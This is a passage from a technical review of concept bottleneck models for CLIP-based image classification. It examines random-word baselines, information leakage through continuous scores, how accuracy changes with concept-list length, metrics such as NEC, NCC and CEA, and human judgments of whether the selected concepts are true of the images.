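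The CUB result also qualifies the original experiment, in which random words lost little even with 256 phrases. Both teams used the same CLIP model but trained their linear layers differently. Yan and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 passes through the data in very large batches, while Wang and Paschke used small batches and set aside a fifth of the training images for validation. The geometry guarantees that a good linear layer exists for a long list, but not that training will find it.

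### Leakage through continuous scores

A short list can also carry more information than its concepts describe, because a concept score is a number on a continuous scale. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained a network to score the remaining images on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then predicted from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so knowing them allowed only guessing, at 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

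The scores helped because they depend on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "yes" and "no", so they contain some information about where the image lies among the others. The score for "is a 4" had a −0.72 correlation with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by a random plane through the space of images, so that the concept was true for images on one side and false for those on the other. The task was again to separate odd from even digits, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7. The classifier received either a network's scores for the concepts ("continuous") or the exact true-or-false labels ("yes or no").

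| Random concepts | Continuous | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 55.8% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 73.3% |
| 50 | 89.7% | 78.2% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 78.3% |

A similar network that received the pixels directly reached 99%. Yes-or-no labels reduce the leakage but don't stop it, because the answers to many arbitrary questions still narrow down where an image lies. Cosine scores from CLIP are continuous, so a classifier can exploit them in the same way.

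### Two linear layers collapse into one

Some bottlenecks train their concept layer instead of taking scores straight from CLIP. In the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, a matrix $W_c$ turns the embedding $f(x)$ from some vision network into concept scores, and a second matrix $W_f$ turns these into outputs for the classes. Together they compute

$$W_f\,\big(W_c f(x)\big) = (W_f W_c)\,f(x) = W f(x),$$

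which has the form of a linear probe. This is the linearity problem of Tapli and colleagues, who conclude that the model's behaviour is independent of the concept set. That is too strong for short lists. With K concepts, $W$ can use at most K directions of the embedding, and the choice of concepts determines which ones.

Experiments show that random words can come close to the accuracy of chosen concepts when the list is long. The experiments used linear bottlenecks trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class part of ImageNet, with embeddings from the vision network ResNet-50. One concept list contained random strings such as "psybxtfoxqxlw", and another contained words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, such as "mancipatio". Accuracy was above 85% with both, compared with 88.0% for GPT-3's concepts and 91.3% for a linear probe. There were 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 numbers in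 a ResNet-50 embedding, so the length of the list did not restrict the classifier.

To fix this, they compute the concept scores with two linear layers separated by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This network is trained to reproduce a vision-language model's scores, and the final classifier remains linear. Because of the ReLU, concept scoring and classification no longer combine into one matrix. With this change, replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 by about 25 points, and the results varied more from run to run.

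The change also lowered accuracy, from 88.0% to 82.3% with GPT-3's concepts. Tapli and colleagues recovered about 3 points through distillation, which trains the final classifier to imitate a linear probe's outputs as well as to predict the labels.

### Does the nonlinear layer force reliance on meaning?

A drop of 25 points shows that accuracy now depends on the list, which is useful. But most of the accuracy remains even without meaningful concepts. The nonlinear model with distillation reaches about 85% with GPT-3's concepts, so it still reaches roughly 60% with random strings, on a task where guessing would give 1%.

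The drop may have little to do with meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a bottleneck with three concepts on artificial data and reached 95.9% accuracy. When they passed the same three concept outputs through a sigmoid, which squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5% because the sigmoid distorted the data in a way that made the task harder to learn. A ReLU could have a similar effect. Scores for random strings may also be harder to reproduce from ResNet-50's embeddings, in which case the bottleneck would lose information regardless of what the strings mean.

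Nonlinearity also doesn't prevent leakage in general. The networks that leaked information about odd and even digits all contained ReLUs. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that a classifier can undo any one-to-one function applied to the scores, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and then recover the embedding as before. Tapli and colleagues use a linear classifier, which can't undo a nonlinear function, but distillation still trains it to match the probe's outputs by any available route. They acknowledge that their distilled models still need testing for leakage.

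Wang and Paschke instead limit how many concepts each decision can use, by arranging the classes in a tree and dividing the list among its branching points. With 60 random phrases on CIFAR-10, a tree with four branching points reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 89.2% for an ordinary bottleneck. With real concepts, the tree reached 91.6%. When each branching point had as many random phrases as the entire ordinary bottleneck, the tree did about as well. Random phrases can therefore still produce high accuracy in a tree, but it takes more of them.

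### Judging a list before training

Accuracy doesn't show whether a long list is irrelevant, so Tapli and colleagues judge a list before training by the entropy of its concept scores. Low entropy means a few concepts fit an image much better than the rest. To compare lists of different lengths, they use only the 100 highest scores for each image, which caps the entropy at $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$.

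The table gives the average entropy for two vision-language models, SAIL and CLIP. GPT-3 supplied the relevant concepts for ImageNet-100 and Places365 (a collection of scene photographs), and human annotators supplied them for CUB.

| Dataset | Model | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| CUB | SAIL | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
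| Places365 | SAIL | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
| ImageNet-100 | CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| CUB | CLIP | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
| Places365 | CLIP | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

With SAIL, the measure works well. An even split over 39 concepts would give an entropy of 3.660, and one over 90 concepts would give 4.504. With CLIP, the relevant list and the Roman law list are almost tied on ImageNet-100, and the Roman law list has lower entropy on both other datasets. Tapli and colleagues' own CLIP figures contradict their claim that relevant concepts achieve the lowest entropy across all datasets and models. Their class-level version of the measure ranks the lists correctly with CLIP on ImageNet-100 and Places365, but by margins of only 0.012 and 0.002.

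They also tried using entropy to clean up a list made of 75% bird attributes and 25% random words. At each step, they removed the concept whose removal lowered entropy the most. They report that 17.9% of the removed concepts were random words, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. But random removal should select random words about 25% of the time, so the percentages probably measure something else. Entropy looks useful for rejecting an irrelevant list when the vision-language model is SAIL, but unproven for choosing individual concepts.

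### What accuracy reveals about a selection rule

If two lists both span the embedding space, they allow the same linear classifiers. Their accuracies can then differ only because of training, so high accuracy is no evidence that either list was well chosen. LaBo's default list for CUB has many times more concepts than a CLIP embedding has dimensions, which helps explain why its selection rule barely beat random selection when all training images were available.

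Accuracy on a long list can still show how easily a classifier learns from it. For example, LaBo's lead is larger with one training image per class.

On shorter lists, the choice of baseline matters. Comparing selected concepts with random words measures the combined effect of the candidate pool and the selection rule, while comparing them with random phrases from the same pool measures the effect of the rule alone. Wang and Paschke report both baselines for their tree model. On CUB, accuracy was 47.1% with random words, 57.5% with random phrases from the pool, and 65.8% with phrases selected with the Lasso. The pool accounts for about 10 points of the improvement and the selection rule for about 8. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding accuracies were 76.5%, 81.3% and 92.3%, so the rule contributed more than the pool.

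Random words are a useful control outside concept bottlenecks too. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested them in zero-shot classification, where CLIP compares an image with a text for each class, without a trained classifier. Adding GPT-3's descriptions to the class names raised average accuracy on eight datasets from 57.34% to 58.56%, and adding random words and characters raised it to 58.57%. The explanation is different here, because the class name stays in every text and the benefit comes mainly from averaging over several versions of it. Accuracy fell to 55.03% when Roth and colleagues swapped descriptions between classes, so the descriptions do affect CLIP's predictions.

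A short list makes accuracy more informative only if the concept scores don't depend on the label. *VLG-CBM* trains its concept layer on annotations from an object detector that checks each image only for the concepts proposed for that image's class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gives examples in which such a model identifies the bird correctly from one or two concepts, even with every concept name replaced by a random phrase like "bird pizza".

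## How does accuracy fall as the number of concepts shrinks?

Shortening the concept list below some length makes the classifier less accurate. The size of the drop depends partly on whether one counts total concepts, concepts per class, nonzero weights, or concepts that affect a given decision.

### Four ways to count

The total K and the number per class k describe the list itself. Two other measures describe how the linear layer uses it. Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class:

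$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y} \big|\{\, i : W_{y,i} \neq 0 \,\}\big|.$$

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, from March 2026, counts contributions instead of weights. Concept $i$ contributes $u_i = |s_i(x)\,W_{y,i}|$ to the output for class $y$ on image $x$. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to a share $\tau$ of the total, averaged over all n images and N classes:

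$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{nN} \sum_{x} \sum_{y} \min\Big\{ m : \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_{(j)} \ge \tau \sum_{i=1}^{K} u_i \Big\},$$

where $u_{(j)}$ is the j-th largest contribution. The paper's experiments use $\tau = 0.95$.

The arctic tern bottleneck at the start of this report has three concepts, one per class, and an NEC of 3 because every class gives every concept some weight. With $\tau = 0.8$, the black cap alone accounts for enough of the tern's output, while the lark and the pelican need two concepts each, so the NCC for that photograph is 1.67.

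In real models the counts can differ far more. Wang and Paschke trained LaBo on CUB with two concepts selected per class, or 400 in total, and measured an NEC of 358, because the linear layer gave each class a noticeable weight on about 90% of the 400 concepts. Their own tree model also had 400 concepts, with an NEC of 109.

NEC can be too strict when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total, even if one class looks very different from photo to photo. ImageNet's pineapples, for instance, may be growing in a field or peeled. NCC allows such a class many concepts as long as each image needs only a few.

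But NCC can change when the predictions don't. Suppose we subtract 0.18 from all three concept scores in the tern example. Every class's output falls by the same 0.18, so the prediction is still "arctic tern". But with $\tau = 0.95$, the tern's output now needs one concept instead of three, because the subtraction removed most of the other two concepts' contributions. NCC values are therefore comparable only between models that standardise their concept scores in the same way.

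Which method is more accurate can also depend on whether concepts are counted in total or per class. With equal totals, the shared lists of Yan and colleagues are more accurate on CUB than LaBo's. But when *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* limits each class to five concepts, LaBo reaches 42.0% on CUB and the method of Yan and colleagues only 3.6%. A shared phrase like "white throat" fits dozens of species, so it takes many such phrases to identify one. LaBo's list contains phrases written for each species, so five of them identify it more accurately than five shared phrases.

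### Where the curve bends

Yang and colleagues varied the number of concepts per class and averaged LaBo's accuracy over their 11 datasets. These are the results with all training images.

| Concepts per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.95 | 83.83 | 84.66 | 85.26 | 85.71 |

Going from one concept per class to five raises accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while going from five to 50 adds only another 1.9.

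The average combines lists of very different lengths. One concept per class means seven concepts for the skin lesions of HAM10000 and 1,000 for ImageNet. LaBo's usual CLIP model has 768-dimensional embeddings, so the ImageNet list can already span the whole embedding space at one concept per class. At ten per class, the lists for seven of the 11 datasets can do so. Much of the flat part of the curve therefore comes from lists long enough for random words to do well too.

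With one training image per class, the list length matters much more. Average accuracy rises from 41.89% with one concept per class to 63.03% with 50. The linear probe of Yang and colleagues averages 51.69%, about 10 points above the shortest lists and 11 below the longest. With all the images, the probe reaches 87.38% and beats LaBo at every length.

A model with less training data benefits from more concepts, even though each concept adds weights to learn, probably because LaBo doesn't learn these weights from scratch. It starts with a higher weight between each class and the concepts selected for that class. Training on a single image probably changes these weights little, so the output for a class stays close to the average score of its own concepts. If CLIP's errors on different concepts were independent, averaging 50 scores would reduce the typical error to about a seventh. Real concepts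 overlap, so the reduction is smaller, but a class with only one concept has no such reduction.

Yan and colleagues compared their learned lists with LaBo's at one and two concepts per class, using a smaller CLIP model.

| Dataset | K | LaBo | Learned list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 60.93 | 63.88 |
| CUB | 400 | 62.61 | 64.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 78.11 | 80.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 84.84 | 87.99 |
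| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.10 | 75.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 76.94 | 77.29 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 80.98 | 87.26 |
| Flowers-102 | 204 | 86.76 | 89.02 |

The learned list is more accurate in every row, but on CIFAR-100 the difference is too small to matter. On CUB, the learned list's accuracy stops rising well before 200 phrases, since it already reaches 64.25% with 64.

Yan and colleagues conclude that a concept list can shrink to about the number of classes without much loss of accuracy. That holds for CUB but not for CIFAR-10, where cutting the list from 20 phrases to 10, the number of classes, lowers accuracy by 7.9 points. The number of classes is therefore a poor guide to list length when there are few classes.

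This is partly because a linear classifier for N classes needs at most N − 1 directions of the embedding. Only the differences between the classes' outputs affect its choice, and N − 1 differences determine all the rest. Nine ideal vectors could therefore reproduce a linear probe on CIFAR-10 exactly, but ten phrases fall well short of it because phrases can't point in arbitrary directions. CUB would need up to 199 ideal vectors, but many species differ in the same few ways, such as size, bill shape and colour, so a few dozen phrases can capture most of what phrases can contribute.

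### How much length is selection worth?

Wang and Paschke measured how accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with the number of random dictionary phrases in an ordinary bottleneck.

| Random phrases | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.5 | 72.0 | 84.0 | 89.8 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 92.6 |

Accuracy starts to fall much faster between 64 and 32 phrases. Above that range, each halving lowers accuracy by less than 2 points, and below it, by between 6 and 12. Results for short random lists also depend heavily on chance. Eight phrases averaged 63.5% in the first set of runs and 56.1% in the second.

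Yan and colleagues used the same CLIP model but trained the linear layer differently. Their eight learned phrases reached 77.5%, slightly more than 16 random ones in either set of runs. Their 20 learned phrases reached 88.0%, between the results for 32 and 64 random ones. On this dataset, good selection seems to improve accuracy about as much as doubling or tripling the length of a random list. It makes the curve bend at a smaller number of concepts, but has little effect on the accuracy at which the curve flattens.

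*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, from June 2026, compares selected and random concept lists from the same pool. The model scores the image and each class name on the listed concepts, multiplies the two scores for each concept, and adds up the five largest products for each class. It has no freely trained linear layer. The table shows accuracy on CUB, where the full pool has 370 concepts. "Coverage" is the share of images in which an object detector found at least one of the listed concepts.

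| Concepts | Ranked list | Random list | Coverage, ranked | Coverage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.62 | 10.92 | 44.80 | 22.59 |
| 100 | 48.08 | 24.25 | 58.91 | 46.56 |
| 200 | 60.16 | 65.54 | 82.90 | 85.41 |
| 300 | 70.74 | 72.44 | 88.64 | 94.15 |
| 370 | 76.46 | – | – | – |

The ranked list is far more accurate at 50 and 100 concepts, but random lists lead by 5.4 points at 200 and by 1.7 at 300. At every length, the list with higher coverage is more accurate, probably because of how the model learns its concepts. The detector searches each training image only for concepts that a language model proposed for that image's class. If none of a species' concepts are on the list, the model gets no positive examples from that species. The ranking favours concepts that respond strongly to many class names, which covers more species at first, but as the list grows, it seems to add concepts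 for species that already have some.

The steep fall is partly a property of this model. It reaches 38.6% accuracy with 50 ranked concepts, whereas Yan and colleagues reached over 60% with 32 phrases and a weaker CLIP model. Their linear layer can use a phrase to distinguish any two species, even if no one proposed the phrase for either. The paper also doesn't report how much accuracy varies across random lists, so the 5.4-point lead at 200 concepts may be partly due to chance.

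The same test on ImageNet, with a pool of 4,751 concepts, gives a much flatter curve.

| Concepts | Ranked list | Random list | Ranked, without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.33 | 64.69 | 63.93 |
| 1,000 | 77.54 | 74.61 | 76.56 |
| 2,000 | 80.38 | 80.01 | 81.75 |
| 3,000 | 80.89 | 81.51 | 81.76 |
| 4,751 | 81.74 | – | 81.74 |

At one concept per class, the ranked list scores 4.2 points below the full pool on ImageNet and 16.3 points below it on CUB. One likely reason is that ImageNet's classes are easier to tell apart, since they range from fish to buildings. But the ImageNet list is also five times as long as the CUB list, so the test can't show how much of the difference is due to similarity between classes.

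The last column shows accuracy when concepts are deleted from the finished model without retraining. On ImageNet, more than half of the concepts can be deleted with no loss of accuracy. On CUB, accuracy with 100 concepts left is 18.8% without retraining and 48.1% with it. Retraining is therefore the better choice for a very short list.

### Five selection rules at the same length

Wang and Paschke also compared selection rules with the total number of concepts fixed, using their tree model, which divides the concepts among four branching points.

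| Rule | CIFAR-10, K = 60 | UCF-101, K = 202 | CUB, K = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.25 | 81.79 | 57.54 |
| Similarity to the images | 83.79 | 80.85 | 52.08 |
| Coverage only | 79.31 | 77.51 | 61.63 |
| LaBo's combined rule | 87.18 | 83.29 | 59.71 |
| Lasso | 92.26 | 85.44 | 65.79 |

Wang and Paschke call the third rule "orthogonality", but it is a version of the facility location function that LaBo uses for coverage. It does worse than random selection on CIFAR-10 and UCF-101 but better on CUB. LaBo's combined rule scores 1.9 points lower than orthogonality on CUB, although Wang and Paschke write that the combined rule outperforms both similarity and orthogonality.

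The Lasso is the most accurate rule on all three datasets, beating the next best by 2 to 5 points. It is the only one of the five that evaluates the concepts jointly by how well they predict the classes. These gaps are larger than one would expect in an ordinary bottleneck with the same total number of concepts, because each branching point on CIFAR-10 has only about 15 concepts. In an ordinary bottleneck with 60 concepts, LaBo's selected phrases were less than 2 points better than random words.

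### Keeping the concepts but cutting the weights

A bottleneck can also keep its full concept list but let each class use fewer of the concepts. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Paschke trained an ordinary bottleneck with concepts from ConceptNet and increased the penalty on its weights. Accuracy fell from 91.4% at an NEC of 57 to 85.9% at 5 and 84.4% at 3. It fell more slowly than with short shared lists, where even eight learned phrases gave only 77.5%. Different classes can keep different concepts, so the model as a whole can still use many of them.

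How far the weights can shrink depends on the concepts. The table gives accuracies from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, both at an NCC of 5 and averaged over six NCC levels from 5 to 30.

| Model | CUB, NCC 5 | CUB, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues | 58.1 | 71.1 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Concepts from CLIP's own features | 48.1 | 66.2 | 60.2 | 70.0 |
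| Concepts from the classifier's own features | 73.7 | 74.2 | 72.2 | 73.6 |

The model in the last row takes its concepts from the network it is meant to replace. A sparse autoencoder finds features in that network, and GPT-4.1 names them and labels example images. The original network reaches 76.7% on CUB and 76.2% on ImageNet. With five contributing concepts, the bottleneck is only 3 to 4 points lower, and allowing more concepts barely improves accuracy. So few concepts are probably enough because the original network has already learned to separate these classes. The loss is larger on skin lesions, where the bottleneck reaches 72.8% with five contributing concepts, compared with 79.4% for the original network.

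These models still leave long lists of concepts to check, 278 for CUB and 2,648 for ImageNet. The concept names also matter only when few concepts contribute. On CUB, the same procedure did about as well with random words as concept names once the number of contributing concepts (NCC) reached 10.

In *ReCBM*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to learn which concepts tend to occur together, imply each other or exclude each other, and to use these relations to fill in missing concept values. For each class, they ranked the concepts and looked for the smallest set from which the model could reconstruct the rest without losing any validation accuracy on either the concepts or the classes.

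On CUB, such sets were found for 166 of the 200 species, with an average of 8.42 out of 112 human-annotated attributes. Wilson's warbler needs only two, a yellow back and black legs, while the palm warbler needs 26. Some sets include traits that the bird lacks, such as a white belly for the scarlet tanager, presumably because their absence rules out other species.

With the true values of the selected attributes, the sets separated one species from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 97.38%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the species itself and the accuracy on everything else, so it can be high even when false alarms are common. If both accuracies were 97.38% and there were 200 equally common species, a test for one species would wrongly accept 2.6% of the birds from the other 199, and only about one in six accepted birds would belong to the right species.

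The sets use eight attributes per species but draw on a list of 112. The 166 sets contain about 1,400 entries in total, so each attribute appears in 12 sets on average. These results also depend on human annotations and true concept values, which a bottleneck based on CLIP scores doesn't have.

### Is there a smallest possible list?

For yes-or-no concepts, there is. K answers have at most $2^K$ combinations, so identifying all N classes requires

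$$2^K \ge N, \qquad \text{or} \qquad K \ge \log_2 N.$$

Distinguishing 200 species requires at least eight binary concepts. If all classes are equally common, accuracy with $K$ concepts and $N$ classes can't exceed $2^K/N$ when there are too few concepts to distinguish every class. For 200 species, this limit is 64% with seven concepts and 16% with five.

This floor doesn't apply to continuous scores, because one score can take many different values. Suppose that three classes always get scores of 1, 2 and 3 on a single concept. A linear layer with constant terms can give class $y$ the output

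$$z_y = 2ys - y^2.$$

For a score of 2, the three outputs are 3, 4 and 3, so the layer correctly chooses class 2. The formula works for any number of classes because $z_y = s^2 - (s-y)^2$ is highest for the class whose number is closest to the score, so one concept could in principle separate all 200 species.

CLIP scores are noisy. Different photographs of the same species get different scores on "black cap", and the ranges for different species overlap. The smallest workable number of concepts therefore depends on how many levels of a score the classifier can reliably tell apart, and on how much the concepts repeat each other. Both vary with the images and the CLIP model, so the number of classes alone doesn't determine the minimum.

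### A single number for accuracy and length

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the floor for yes-or-no concepts to combine accuracy and list length into one measure, Concept-Efficient Accuracy (CEA). With $b = \lceil \log_2 N \rceil$, the floor rounded up to a whole number, it is

$$\mathrm{CEA} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{(\log_b K)^{\beta}}.$$

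When a concept list has the minimum length, $K = b$, the denominator of CEA is 1 and CEA equals accuracy. For longer lists, CEA is lower than accuracy. The exponent $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty, and Zhao and colleagues use 0.25.

LaBo's reported accuracy on CUB is 66.8% with 10,000 concepts. CUB has 200 species, so the base is 8, and $\log_8 10{,}000$ is 4.43. Raising this to the power 0.25 gives 1.45. Dividing 66.8 by 1.45 gives about 46, close to the published value of 46.1.

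At this exponent, shortening a list from 10,000 concepts to 1,000 raises CEA by only 7.5% if accuracy stays the same. A model with 10,000 concepts and 70% accuracy therefore scores the same as one with 1,000 concepts and 65.1% accuracy, although the second is far easier to check.

The base of the logarithm comes from information theory, but the exponent does not, and changing the exponent can change which model scores higher. In the same comparison, the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues has an accuracy of 58.6% and a CEA of 45.7, which implies roughly 280 concepts. The table recalculates both scores for other exponents.

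| Exponent β | LaBo | Label-free model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy alone) | 66.8 | 58.6 |
| 0.1 | 57.6 | 53.1 |
| 0.25 | 46.1 | 45.7 |
| 0.3 | 42.7 | 43.5 |
| 0.5 | 31.7 | 35.6 |

The order reverses at an exponent of about 0.27, just above the value Zhao and colleagues chose. The exponent also affects which list length scores best for a single method. For the lists that Yan and colleagues learned on CUB, CEA is highest at 64 phrases with an exponent of 0.25, at 32 phrases with 0.5, and at 16 phrases with 1.

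The base $b$ is also questionable. Zhao and colleagues derive it for yes-or-no concepts, but their own model passes continuous scores to its linear layer. A list shorter than $b$ has a CEA above its accuracy, and with two classes the base is 1, so the logarithm is undefined. A plot of accuracy against K avoids these problems and lets readers decide how much to value a shorter list.

### Comparing results across CLIP models

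A plot of accuracy against the number of concepts is useful only if all its points come from the same image encoder. Here are published accuracies for LaBo on CUB, along with linear probe accuracies from the same papers.

| Source | CLIP model | Concepts | LaBo | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 10,000 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 66.8 | 67.4 |
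| Wang and Paschke | ViT-B/32 | 400 | 65.1 | 71.7 |
| Yan and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 400 | 62.6 | – |

The first three rows don't isolate the effect of cutting the list from 10,000 concepts to 400, because the CLIP model changes too. Accuracy drops by less than 2 points between the second and third rows, but by 17 between the first and third. The last two rows use the same CLIP model and the same number of concepts but still differ by 2.5 points, probably because the teams trained their linear layers differently.

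The encoder also changes the multimodal model's accuracy on CUB, from 58.8% with CLIP's ResNet-50 to 84.6% with DINOv2, a stronger vision network.

The accuracy gap between a bottleneck and a linear probe on the same embeddings is a fairer comparison. For LaBo on CUB with 10,000 concepts, the gap is 2.6 points with ViT-L/14 and 0.6 points with ResNet-50. With ViT-B/32 and 400 concepts, it is 6.6 points.

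## Are the selected concepts true of the images and useful to people?

A concept list can classify images accurately and still explain the classifications badly. On CIFAR-10, LaBo reaches 97.8% accuracy with all the training images, yet its three most heavily weighted concepts for "frog" are "popular pet because it is easy to care for", "two short, sharp horns on its head" and "croak". A photograph can't show a sound or how easy an animal is to keep, and most frogs have no horns. A phrase can also be true and visible while CLIP's score for it depends on something else in the picture, and accuracy alone doesn't reveal this either.

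### How people judged LaBo's concepts

Yang and colleagues asked 477 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to check LaBo's concepts against photographs. For each of the 11 datasets they drew 20 classes at random and took the five concepts with the highest weights for each class. An annotator saw one phrase and 12 photographs and marked those that the phrase described. Two of the 12 were controls from other classes. The other ten depended on which of two measures the task was for:

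- **Factuality** uses ten photographs of the class that the concept is supposed to describe. The score is the share that annotators marked.
- **Groundability** uses the ten photographs with the highest CLIP scores for the phrase, whatever their class. The score is again the share marked, so it measures whether people agree with CLIP about where the concept appears.

Three people judged each concept, and pairs of annotators agreed 69.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues discarded the 18% of annotations in which someone had marked a control photograph. This rule may penalise broad phrases such as "white belly", which could correctly describe a control photograph of another bird.

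The table gives averages over the 11 datasets, in percent. "Random selection" replaces the submodular selection rule. "Random starting weights" keeps the rule but drops the higher initial weights between a class and its own concepts.

| | LaBo | Random selection | Random starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 24.0 | 22.8 | 14.1 |
| Groundability | 14.1 | 22.5 | 20.2 |
| Not visual | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
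| Makes no sense | 8.0 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Unknown words | 10.2 | 10.5 | 10.7 |

Submodular selection barely improves factuality and lowers groundability by 8.4 points. All the scores are low. Camera angle partly explains the 24% factuality, because a true phrase about a bird's belly doesn't fit a photograph taken from behind. It is a weaker explanation for the low groundability, which is measured on the ten photographs that CLIP ranks as the best matches for each phrase. People agreed with only one or two of those ten matches.

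Yang and colleagues attribute this to selecting for coverage and discriminability, which favours more varied and specific phrases that are harder for CLIP to match to images. They suspect phrases that combine several properties, such as "small white bird with a black cap". CLIP may give that phrase a high score for any small white bird, while a person looks for the cap. Another possible cause is that the discriminability term uses CLIP's own scores, so it rewards a phrase whose scores differ between classes even if they differ for the wrong reason. Evaluating lists chosen for coverage alone could help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't do this.

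Yang and colleagues report the opposite result on ImageNet, where they say both scores fall when they remove the selection rule. Their tables support this only for factuality. If the averages above are plain means, the results for the other ten datasets imply that factuality on ImageNet is about 51% for LaBo and 42% for random selection, but groundability is about 35% for LaBo and 38% for random selection. Without ImageNet, the difference in factuality nearly disappears (21.3% against 20.9%), and groundability is lower with LaBo's rule on every dataset except the one of skin lesions.

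The ImageNet test also included concepts from Wikipedia sentences and WordNet definitions. Annotators rated these well below GPT-3's concepts on both measures, but models trained on all the training images had accuracies between 83.9% and 84.1% across the three sources.

### When CLIP scores something else

Bird attributes allow a more direct test of CLIP's scores, because CUB records which of its 312 attributes each photograph shows. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) compared these annotations with CLIP's similarity scores using the AUC, the probability that an example with the attribute scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. CLIP reached 0.54 with one model and 0.565 with a larger one. A linear predictor trained on the annotations reached 0.88 and 0.86 from the same image embeddings, so noisy annotations can't explain CLIP's low AUC. The embeddings contain attribute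 information that similarity to the attribute's text doesn't retrieve. CLIP did better on scene attributes, with an AUC of about 0.74.

These poor scores hardly affect classification. Panousis and Marcos trained bottlenecks that activate only some of the 312 attributes for each image. With the larger CLIP model and the same method of choosing active attributes, accuracy was 76.4% using CLIP's scores and 77.5% using the trained predictor's, and both versions used 10 to 14 attributes per image. According to the annotations, 18% of the active attributes were correct with CLIP's scores and 54% with the predictor's. Random picks would be right about 10% of the time, judging by two example birds that have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes.

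### Filtering out what no photograph shows

To remove invisible concepts, Kim and colleagues add a term to LaBo's objective that favours phrases whose CLIP scores vary from picture to picture. On the skin lesion dataset, the phrases with the most varied scores include "dark brown or black mole with irregular borders", and those with the least varied include "considered to be low-risk" and "others may require medical or surgical treatment".

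The filter raised accuracy by about 3 points with 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class and changed the explanations. LaBo misclassified one photograph of a basal cell carcinoma, and its top concept for the correct class was "early detection and treatment of skin lesions can help prevent skin cancer". With the filter, the top concept was "surrounded by red, inflamed skin" and the prediction was correct.

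A phrase's scores can vary across images even if CLIP isn't responding to what the phrase means. "Nose, ears, lips, and hands" is among the five phrases with the most varied scores, though a close-up of a lesion rarely shows any of them. "Some nevi may also itch or bleed" remains among the top concepts in another of the paper's examples. The filter also can't detect false phrases, and Kim and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the filtered lists.

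### Correcting a prediction with one score

Yan and colleagues tested their short lists on people only once. They compared their four learned phrases for CIFAR-10 with each of 100 random sets of four from the same pool, and five crowd workers per pair judged which set was more useful for telling the ten classes apart. The learned set got 31.6% of the votes, the random sets got 19.0%, and 49.4% were ties. Because every set had four phrases, the test didn't measure whether people do better with a short list.

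They also argue that a short list makes a model easy to correct. In four examples from CUB, including a least auklet and a white-throated sparrow, they corrected a wrong prediction by changing a single CLIP score by 0.03. They contrast this with the bottleneck of Koh and colleagues, where a user has to change a group of concepts.

The arithmetic of a linear layer makes such corrections unsurprising. Raising the score of concept $i$ by $\delta$ changes the lead of class $y$ over class $y'$ by

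$$(W_{y,i} - W_{y',i})\,\delta.$$

In the earlier example of a tern against the light, the model scored the pelican 0.014 higher than the tern. The weights for "black cap" differ by 0.7 between the two birds, so raising the cap's score by anything over 0.02 corrects the prediction, whether or not CLIP's original score for the cap was wrong. A successful correction therefore shows only that the weights for that concept differ enough, not that the user found the error.

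Real users would also have to decide which of 32 scores is wrong, often without knowing the species. They can tell whether a cap is visible, but not whether its cosine score should be 0.21 or 0.24. Yan and colleagues chose a change of 0.03 because it worked in practice. They don't report how often a single change succeeds, and the appendix they call "user studies" in the main text contains only more examples. The corrections in the Matryoshka experiments were also simulated.

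### Can a short list explain varied images?

Srivastava and colleagues object that a limited number of concepts makes it hard to explain diverse images. When no phrase on the list fits a bird, the explanation has to use phrases that don't fit. For instance, none of the 32 phrases that Yan and colleagues selected for CUB describes the colour of a bird's legs, so no explanation can include it.

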